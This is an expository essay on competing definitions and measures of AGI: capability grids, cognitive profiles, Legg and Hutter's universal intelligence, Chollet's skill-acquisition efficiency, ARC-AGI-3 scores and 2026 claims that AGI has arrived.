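One of their rules is to judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it. An AGI need not think or understand as people do, or be conscious. Their reasons are practical, since there is no agreed way to detect consciousness in a machine, and what a machine can do matters more for its effects on the world than how it works. Like Nilsson, they judge a system by what it could do if someone used it, and they rate autonomy on a separate scale.

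Hendrycks and colleagues don't fully accept the rule that a definition of AGI should ignore how a system does a task. They test narrow abilities one at a time because a system might complete a broader task by compensating for an ability it lacks. Morris and colleagues would accept a right answer that a model finds by searching the web, at least if people doing the same task could search too.

The grid has no list of tasks because Morris and colleagues think nobody could list everything that a general intelligence can do. They propose a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding. To show that a system falls short of a level, a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't. To reach a level, a system must pass a very high share of the benchmark, though probably not all of it, since people are inconsistent too. *Definitional alignment before capability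 alignment* (2026), which scores definitions of AGI on how well they would settle a dispute, praises the grid for treating generality and autonomy explicitly. But it marks the grid down because the link between levels and percentiles needs more detail and there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or benchmarks. The laboratory that wrote the scheme also remains tied to the choice of benchmarks and to certification.

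Another weakness is that the grid has only two columns for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees and that regulators need to know the degree to forecast a system's effects. They propose six:

- G.0: the system can't do a task in any domain.
- G.1: it masters one task, such as a single game, and can't transfer the skill even to close relatives.
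- G.2: it masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: it works across domains that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creative work.
- G.4: it works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: it can do every human cognitive task in every domain.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo at G.1 and a Waymo driverless car at G.2, because driving combines many related tasks. They place both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3. For systems near the bottom, the scale is a clear improvement on the word "narrow", which covers both a Go program and a car that copes with city traffic. It helps less near the top, where the arguments about AGI are. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was plainly more capable than ChatGPT-3.5, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel capture that difference with separate scales for autonomy, influence on the surroundings and complexity of goals.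 Telling G.3 from G.4 would require counting the domains of human thought, and the scale doesn't list them.

### Measuring people on the same tests

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a March 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Morris and Shane Legg, lists eight basic mental faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition.

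They also want to test people, because in their view earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their procedure has three stages:

1. Give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no model has trained on them, and an independent body should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults. The sample should be representative of the population among those with at least a secondary education.
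3. Work out, for each faculty, what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The ten percentages are its cognitive profile.

A system below the median person in any faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. One above the median in all ten would match at least half the sample in each. Burnell and colleagues want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions, even about a system in the 99th percentile in every faculty, because no practical sample captures everything that people can do.

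Nobody can complete such a profile yet because some of the tests don't exist. There are good benchmarks for problem solving and knowledge, but large gaps for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are also public, so models may have seen the answers. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a blog post introducing the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a hackathon on the data-science site Kaggle to build the missing benchmarks.

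The two lists of ten differ, although both come from the psychology of human intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics and speed their own domains. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind put knowledge of mathematics under memory and measure speed separately from the faculties, because it depends partly on hardware. Only their list has separate entries for attention and metacognition. A system could therefore do better on one profile than on the other, and psychology alone doesn't determine which is right.

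### Why a profile is useful

Developers can't tell from an overall pass or fail what to work on. The job test can show that a system failed as a paralegal, but not whether it misread the documents, forgot the client's instructions or planned badly. Separate scores for reading, memory and planning narrow down the cause. Users can also see from a profile where to be careful. Someone who saw GPT-5's scores would know to trust its algebra more than its memory of last week's meeting.

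Such tests also take far fewer resources than weeks of supervised work in each of many occupations, so researchers can repeat them for every new model.

A profile is also more stable than a list of jobs, because whether a system can remember a story it read yesterday does not depend on the labour market. Hendrycks and colleagues refuse to define AGI by economic value because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Some of their own test questions will go out of date, since they ask about current affairs and popular culture, but these carry only a few points, and testers can replace them without changing the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that their examples are in English and would need adapting to other cultures.

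### Do tests made for people measure a machine?

Intelligence tests may mislead about machines for the same reason chess did. Psychologists used factor analysis to identify clusters of abilities in people, and a machine's abilities may cluster differently. GPT-5's scores were evidence of this, since psychologists who had studied only people would not have expected perfect mathematics alongside no memory storage.

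In 2023, Morris and colleagues thought an AGI benchmark might include tests from psychology, but only after someone had checked that the tests suit computers. This is a question of construct validity, which means whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, Burnell and colleagues note that if a system may search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the result reflects its searching and not its memory. Taking the tools away solves that problem, but people use the system with its tools, so the test no longer measures what they use. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system and giving the human sample the same tools. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, the software and tools around it.

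Some abilities also have no good human counterpart. Language models, for example, take in text without seeing or hearing it. Hendrycks and colleagues give 3 points for generating images and short videos, including a video of somebody typing, which hardly any well-educated adult could produce from scratch. This part of the score is based more on what AI companies sell than on human psychology.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they test dozens of narrow abilities separately instead of using one test to stand for many. They also require checks for memorised answers and let testers switch to better tests as these appear. This answers much of the objection, because a system that can do every task on the list, including reworded versions, has those abilities whatever the statistics of human test scores. But the list still includes only a sample of the possible tasks. Its example for adaptation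 is a card-sorting game in which the player must work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". In a person, success at the game suggests flexibility elsewhere. A machine might have learned the game and little more, and the tester would have to invent new games to find out.

### Can an average hide a zero?

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the scores for the ten domains, so a high score in one makes up for a low score in another. They give the example of a system that scores 90% in total but zero on long-term storage. Such a system would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited its use.

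Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the totals with averages that give low scores more weight. The method raises each score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the lowest scores count for more, and as p approaches negative infinity, only the lowest score matters. A system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another has an ordinary average of 50, a geometric average (the limit as p approaches 0) of 30, and a harmonic average (p equal to −1) of 18.

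GPT-5's ordinary average was 58%, one percentage point above the figure in the current text of *A Definition of AGI*. Its geometric average was 16% and its harmonic average was zero. GPT-4's ordinary average was 27%, and its geometric and harmonic averages were both zero. Fourati prefers to average over all values of p from −1 (the harmonic average) to 1 (the ordinary average), which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

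These particular numbers should not carry much weight. A geometric average is zero if any score is zero. Fourati avoids this by treating a zero as one millionth, which gives 16%, but one thousandth would have given about 31%. Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. But a share of puzzles solved and an average of ten abilities are on different scales, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

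The underlying criticism is still right, and it also applies within domains. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for reasoning despite scoring zero for adaptation, and 6 out of 10 for hearing despite scoring zero for speech sounds, rhythm and musical judgement.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded that the total could mislead, and they recommend publishing the profile with it. Their further defence is that only 100% counts as AGI. At 100% there are no weak scores to hide, and every kind of average gives the same answer. The choice of average therefore affects claims about progress, such as GPT-5 being more than halfway to AGI, but not the definition.

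### Why a high score might not yield a worker

Hendrycks and colleagues measure general abilities and leave out specialised know-how, such as what a well-educated adult would still have to learn to become an accountant or an electrician. They say that the score does not directly predict automation, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks.

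Specialised knowledge is probably the smaller obstacle, since a system that really scored 100% could store what it learned and might be trained like any new graduate. The larger one is that the tests are short and mostly separate. In one, the system must say whether a shopper who picks up a sealed can of crisps knows that the crisps are mouldy, whereas a receptionist has to keep track of what a dozen people know, all day, while answering the phone. Burnell and colleagues say there are good theoretical reasons to expect each of their faculties to matter for real work, but that researchers still have to demonstrate the links. They add that a worker's usefulness also depends on habits, such as willingness to take risks, which a cognitive profile doesn't cover. They therefore see their tests as a complement to trials on real work, useful mainly for explaining why a system failed such a trial.

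Conversely, a system with a poor profile might still do a job well and pass the job test by using workarounds that Hendrycks and colleagues distrust, such as a very large context window in place of memory. They predict that these workarounds will fail when the work stretches over weeks, and a long enough trial in a real workplace would show whether they are right.

Anyone scoring a profile must also decide how much each ability should count. In the ten-domain score, working out an unstated rule from feedback is worth 1 point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Someone who thinks intelligence is mostly the ability to cope with the unfamiliar would change the weights drastically, or drop the list and test only that ability.

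## The case for defining AGI by how efficiently it learns new skills

Some researchers would define AGI without a list of abilities, because such a list, like a list of jobs, covers what a system can already do. They see intelligence as the ability to learn to do new things. An AGI would then be a machine that can learn anything a person can learn, about as quickly as a person does.

### A score across every possible environment

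After collecting some seventy definitions of intelligence, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
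- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The reward is a number.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
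- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

E contains infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. For example, a sensible person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

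Suppose there were only two environments. In one, the agent chooses up or down and gets a reward whenever its choice differs from its last one. In the other, it plays chess. Suppose also that the shortest program for the alternating game is 5 bits long and the shortest for chess is 10 bits, although real ones would be longer. The weights are then 1/32 and 1/1,024. A chess machine that always wins but never learns to alternate scores 0 × 1/32 + 1 × 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A simple learner that collects 90% of the reward in the alternating game and none at chess scores 0.9 × 1/32 + 0 × 1/1,024, or about 0.028, nearly thirty times as much. If the learner then came to play chess perfectly, its score would rise only to about 0.029.

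Legg and Hutter want a learner to score higher than a specialist, because a small change in the rules of chess would make Deep Blue useless, while Kasparov would still be a formidable player. It is harder to accept that mastering chess adds little to the total score. Skill at the work done in an office or a hospital would add almost nothing, because either place would take a very long program to describe.

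Nobody can calculate the score of a real system. To be sure of K, one would have to run every shorter program and check that none of them also describes the environment. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) attributes the difficulty to this, the halting problem. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, and although nobody can check for every pattern, the definition still guides the tests that statisticians use. A practical version might sample environments and replace K with a measure that also counts running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) attempts to build one.

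Two other features make it hard to use this measure to define AGI. Program length depends on the programming language, so choosing a different language can reverse the ranking of two agents. More importantly, the scale has no reference point for human ability. Legg and Hutter do not know how well people would score, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score higher.

Legg and Hutter's measure rewards fast learning, because an agent loses reward while it is still finding out what works. But an agent that starts with all the answers loses none, and they accept that this is true even if the agent only looks up its answers in a gigantic table.

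### How to buy a skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill at any one task without making a system more intelligent.

One way to give a program skill without intelligence is to build in knowledge. Suppose an engineer studies the puzzles in an IQ test, works out how to solve them and writes the solutions into a program. The program gets a high score, but only the engineer has used intelligence. Chollet calls the knowledge a system has before it attempts a task its "priors", and Deep Blue consisted almost entirely of them.

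The other way is to add data. Chollet's example is a program that plays a video game using a table of an enormous number of game situations, each stored with a good action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and takes the action stored with it. With enough entries, it can beat the best human players at any game for which a computer can generate unlimited examples. But adding entries doesn't make it better at handling a situation unlike any in the table.

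Real systems have shown the same weakness. OpenAI Five beat top professionals at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. Within days of the public being able to play against it, non-champion players found strategies that reliably beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Skill at a game is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a machine. No person can practice for 45,000 years, so someone who plays well must have learned from a modest number of games.

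This is a strong argument against inferring general intelligence from one skill, or even from ten. It is weaker against the job test, which covers a long list of jobs and includes secret projects. But companies can pay to train AI systems in many skills. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, says that AI can automate work wherever the model knows the subject well and can get exact feedback on its answers. It expects companies to pay for the necessary data and checking programs first in the fields where they will earn the money back. A system could pass more of the job test each year this way without learning any faster.

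### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", the rate at which a system turns what it knows and what it experiences into new skills. For a single task, his formula is roughly:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks people care about. Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty are each measured as a fraction of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the part of that solution already present in the system at the start. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while practising, and if a slow learner needs the same lesson many times, each repetition counts. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution missing from both the original system and the simplest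 program that would have scored perfectly during practice. If the final test only repeats the practice, the difficulty is zero and success adds nothing to the intelligence score.

For example, suppose two systems reach the same standard at a game, with skill set at 1, difficulty at 0.5 and priors at 0.1 for both. The first needs experience of 0.4, so it scores (1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second needs 1.9, so it scores (1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 + 1.9) = 0.25. By this measure, the first system is four times as intelligent as the second.

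Chollet also measures these quantities by the length of the shortest program, so nobody can calculate his formula exactly either. He says he means it as a guide for designing tests, not as the "one true" definition.

Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about measuring all intelligence on a single absolute scale. He thinks human intelligence is general only in the way an athlete's fitness is general. A fit person can climb, swim and play basketball but cannot survive on Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. He therefore wants to compare machines with people on tasks that people can learn, which supplies the human standard that Legg and Hutter's measure lacks.

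One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though he agrees that efficient learning is a sign of it. This seems right, since a doctor who recognises a rare disease at once is using her intelligence even if the case teaches her nothing. Efficient learning alone would also be an odd definition of AGI, because a system might learn everything quickly and still know too little to be useful. Chollet partly avoids this problem by comparing systems only at a fixed level of skill that both can reach.

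### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

In Chollet's view, a fair test needs tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, and nobody should be able to generate unlimited practice material for it. It should also assume only the knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as basic number and geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things act towards goals.

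In 2019 he published a set of puzzles based on this idea, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. Language models did badly for five years, until developers built models that reason at length before answering. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in March 2025, take people about five minutes each.

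The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers then gave their models the skill through training, whether or not they meant to. A model can invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the correct ones. While checking a score by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation noticed the model referring to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the standard ARC colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test.

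ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. Each shows a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, and the game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter. There are no instructions, numbers, letters or familiar symbols. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

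Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying recorded human moves, to show how little such a score means. It keeps another 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its competition. These games are harder than the public ones, and most work differently.

The score for each level is the number of actions people take on their first try divided by the number the system takes, with the result squared. Thinking doesn't count as an action. If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it gets 25%, and if it needs 100, the formula gives 1%. Squaring penalises systems that try everything until something works, as the two best entries in a 2025 preview contest did. To save money, testers stop a system once it has used five times the human number of actions.

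Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, which add up to 15. Suppose a system matches people on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2, matches them on level 3 and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) ÷ 15, or 30%. The overall score is the average across all games.

Ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten finished each one. A typical person might not finish them all. The foundation had tried out 414 candidate games and rejected any that people found too hard. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. This leaves out people who gave up, so the baseline is somewhat harder to match than an ordinary person's performance.

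This method measures only part of what Chollet defined. It counts the experience a system gets inside the game but not the prior knowledge it brings. In 2019 Chollet wrote that such a test should not be used on systems with more built-in knowledge than people, and language models have far more. The designers try to make that knowledge useless by making every game new. How well this works depends on how much the games differ from the training data.

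### What the models scored

At the launch, every leading model scored below 1%. Some of the gap with people may have had little to do with learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports a side experiment with five text games that imitate public ARC-AGI-3 games. On these, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 29 steps per level, against 47 for people. The imitations were not exact, because some of the original puzzles are spatial, and five games is a small sample. Still, the same model had scored 0.4% on the official test, so the grids were probably part of its problem.

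In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the score was "scandalously" bad for a model that was helping to solve famous mathematical problems, but also about twenty times its predecessor's. He added that if the trend continued, models would reach the maximum score by the end of the year. Later that month, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI argued that the official harness was lowering the model's score. OpenAI's own harness kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and compressed long histories. With that harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

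ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways and published the results on 3 September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The "provider adapter" harness adds the two features of OpenAI's harness, retained reasoning and compression. The table gives the scores for the 55 games used to test commercial models, with costs to the nearest hundred dollars.

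| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

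With the provider adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to play more efficiently than AI even after AI could finish the games.

Astra did this partly by taking unusually precise notes. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. In a separate trial where it could also run code, it wrote small programs for individual games, including one that predicted how patrolling guards would move.

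The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that OpenAI announced an AGI era based on the higher score. The title is only half right, because the 62.7% also came from a harness. ARC Prize's original complaint was about harnesses designed around particular games. With one of these, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The provider adapter, by contrast, contains no advice about the games. People also remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the 99.9% seems the fairer comparison with them. The standard harness is still useful for comparing different companies' models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it.

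Efficiency also depends on what one counts. By the standard of ARC-AGI-3, Astra learned the games more efficiently than people, but its best run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. In 2019, Chollet mentioned computing, time and energy as other things that a measure could include.

Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. The page has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, so it doesn't separate the two harnesses. Smaller models remain far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on the games, so doing well on the older puzzles doesn't guarantee that a model can learn a new game.

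### Did the bar move?

ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI, though OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman did. It said it had made clear at the launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Each game has fixed rules and a definite end, while the real world is more complicated and open-ended. Gary Marcus took a similar view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the model a genuine advance but expected it to have trouble with open-ended tasks, and said the key question was how robust its new ability was.

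Critics can reasonably reply that the test has "AGI" in its name and that ARC Prize looks for a new gap whenever a machine closes the old one. ARC Prize responds that passing was always necessary for AGI but never sufficient, just as learner drivers must be able to park to get a licence but must also pass the rest of the driving test.

The record mostly supports ARC Prize. In both April and September it defined AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The April report also called the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target" that would need new tests. The rules of ARC-AGI-3 did change, but the changes made the test easier for AI. The standard at launch was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and by April it was the median player. The official leaderboard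 at first allowed no special harness, but since September it has also reported results with the provider adapter.

But the foundation invited the misunderstanding. It wrote in April that the leaderboard should help the public sense how close models are to human-level general intelligence. A leaderboard can only do that if high scores are meaningful as well as low ones. Readers had learned in March that a score of 0.4% meant a machine was far from AGI, so they were bound to wonder what 99.9% meant.

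Astra's near-perfect play in the ARC-AGI-3 games removes one good reason for denying that it is AGI. How much more the result shows depends on how well the games predict other abilities. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a good benchmark should establish this statistically, by comparing its results with results on a range of real tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 report instead notes that ARC-AGI-1 picked out the first reasoning models shortly before such models became useful for programming, which is encouraging but only one case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for using computers, so near-perfect play in the games did not bring near-perfect computer work.

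ARC Prize's approach implies a point at which it should stop. Its report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes being easy for people and hard for AI as an important feature of the tasks. If designers searched seriously and found no more such tasks, the gap they set out to measure would be gone. But for its next benchmarks, ARC Prize is considering open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own abilities. Most people would find these very hard. A test of them might be worth having, but a machine could fail it and still be able to learn everything an ordinary person can.

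## The views that AGI is already here or is not one event

The job test, the ten-domain profile and ARC Prize's games treat AGI as a threshold that some system will be the first to cross. Some researchers think that language models crossed it years ago and that critics have been adding requirements ever since. Others think there is no such threshold, either because "general" has no fixed meaning or because machines overtake people at different tasks at very different times.

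### General since the first chatbots

In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that ChatGPT and its rivals had achieved the most important parts of AGI.

Their argument depends on what makes a system narrow. Engineers build a narrow system by choosing a task, collecting examples of it and training the system on them. Training it on fifty tasks doesn't make it general, because it can still do only the tasks its engineers chose. A language model can attempt tasks that nobody foresaw. For example, a user can ask for "equiantonyms" and explain that these are pairs of words with opposite meanings and the same number of letters. A model whose training data didn't include the word can work from the explanation. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it lets a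 model attempt any task that someone can describe, including tasks that weren't in its training data.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limit their claim to information tasks that people can do, that can be posed and answered in words, and that have a measurable result. They admit that the models of 2023 invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but they compare those models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, and every later computer improved on it, but it was already general because, unlike its predecessors, it could run programs with loops and conditions.

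Agüera y Arcas still held this view after the release of Astra. He told Musser that predicting the next word is a special task because doing it well requires knowing a great deal about the world. In people, language is a separate faculty, and someone who loses it through brain damage may still play chess or do mathematics. He sees no such clean separation in language models, so a model that masters language can do many other things.

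One weakness of the comparison with ENIAC is that a slow computer with enough memory eventually gets the same answer as a fast one, while a chatbot that got a sum wrong in 2023 might never have got it right. The argument shows that the models were general, and Google DeepMind's researchers agreed when they rated ChatGPT as "emerging AGI". But it doesn't show that the models were good enough to do anyone's job, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves wrote that passing a law or medical exam doesn't qualify a model to practise.

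They blame some of the resistance to their view on loyalty to other theories of intelligence. Gary Marcus, for example, has long argued that AGI needs machinery for manipulating symbols. They reply that if this is a rule about how AGI must work inside, passing a good test should be enough, and if it isn't, the test needs improving. If it is a prediction that systems without the machinery will fail, any such system that passes refutes it.

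Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, dismissed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay as another breathless prediction, like Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision would take one summer to solve. In September 2026, Marcus found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that Astra built symbolic descriptions of each game in the notes it wrote while playing ARC-AGI-3. But Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had written in 2023 that neural networks readily learn symbolic representations during training, which seems to be what happened.

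Musser also reports two objections from veterans of the AGI community. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, says that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple question. He expects it to have read far less than people and to learn and reason much better. His objection to reading the whole internet is close to Chollet's point about skill gained from large amounts of training data. But a system that learns and reasons much better than people goes beyond human ability, and Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence.

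Ben Goertzel, who has been using Astra, says it is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself. He also says it lacks a creative spark. Doing everything one capable person could do would be a strong result under most definitions of AGI, so his case against Astra has to depend on creativity.

### Holding machines to the standard for people

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* Comment that language models already have general intelligence. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego. Erika Johnson, who described the essay for the university, quotes Chen's summary: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

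The four academics begin by arguing that a machine does not need to know everything, master every skill or avoid all error to be generally intelligent, because no person does. They also think that its mind does not have to work like a human one and that it does not need a body. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Language models make things up, but people have false memories and still do valuable work.

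They then judge the models by increasingly demanding evidence, as they think we judge people:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

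In February they thought the best models had reached the first two. By September there was a candidate for the third. The AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, reports that OpenAI announced that an internal model had generated a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

The strongest part of this case is the principle that people and machines should be judged by the same standard. A critic who says that a model can't be intelligent because it makes silly mistakes has to explain why people who make them are intelligent. But the same evidence isn't always equally strong for both. An olympiad medal is better evidence of wider ability in a teenager than in a machine, for the same reason that skill at chess was.

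Valerio Capraro, Marcus and Walter Quattrociocchi raised a similar objection to claims that AGI had arrived. In a summary relayed by the blog post *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro argues that such claims substitute success on benchmarks for the older standard of robustness, reliability and the ability to generalise, and that doing well on benchmarks is different from coping with novelty. He adds that completely different processes can produce the same answer. This matters only if the processes would answer some other question differently, which is a reason to ask more varied questions.

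Another blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that the four academics treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same. The difference matters for the job test because Chen and colleagues say that autonomy does not add to a system's intelligence, and that speed and profit may result from general intelligence but are not part of it. They could therefore be right about intelligence even if no current model could hold down a job.

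Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, said that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which is based on work. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She said, for example, that Opus 4.5 could not yet run a vending machine at a profit. She thought agents could beat human experts at one-off tasks but did worse on long, open-ended projects because they were poor at learning on the job and had inflexible long-term memories. Ball and Cotra used the same standard, so evidence about work could settle their disagreement.

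### What Brockman and Huang meant

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left it to readers to decide whether the model qualified, but gave his own opinion as "I think we're there", according to Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

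He explained himself more fully before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. People at OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, he said, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that people had their own definitions. He cared whether a system could learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs, however it did so. He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's thresholds for AGI.

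Brockman was therefore claiming less than the headlines suggested. He predicted that several definitions would be met at about the same time, without choosing one. This claim is hard to refute, because showing that Astra fails one definition does not show that it fails the others.

On 6 September, Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. He had said something similar in March, but that time he was answering a question that defined AGI. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang thought that AGI in this sense already existed (Fortune, 2026). He pointed to the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia (TechSpot, 2026). In August he told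 investors that the AGI milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks.

Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that the September post did not mention the billion-dollar company. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told her that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this remained hypothetical until somebody saw it happen. The post mentioned Nvidia's products, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Huang promised the 400,000 extra GPUs on the same day that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

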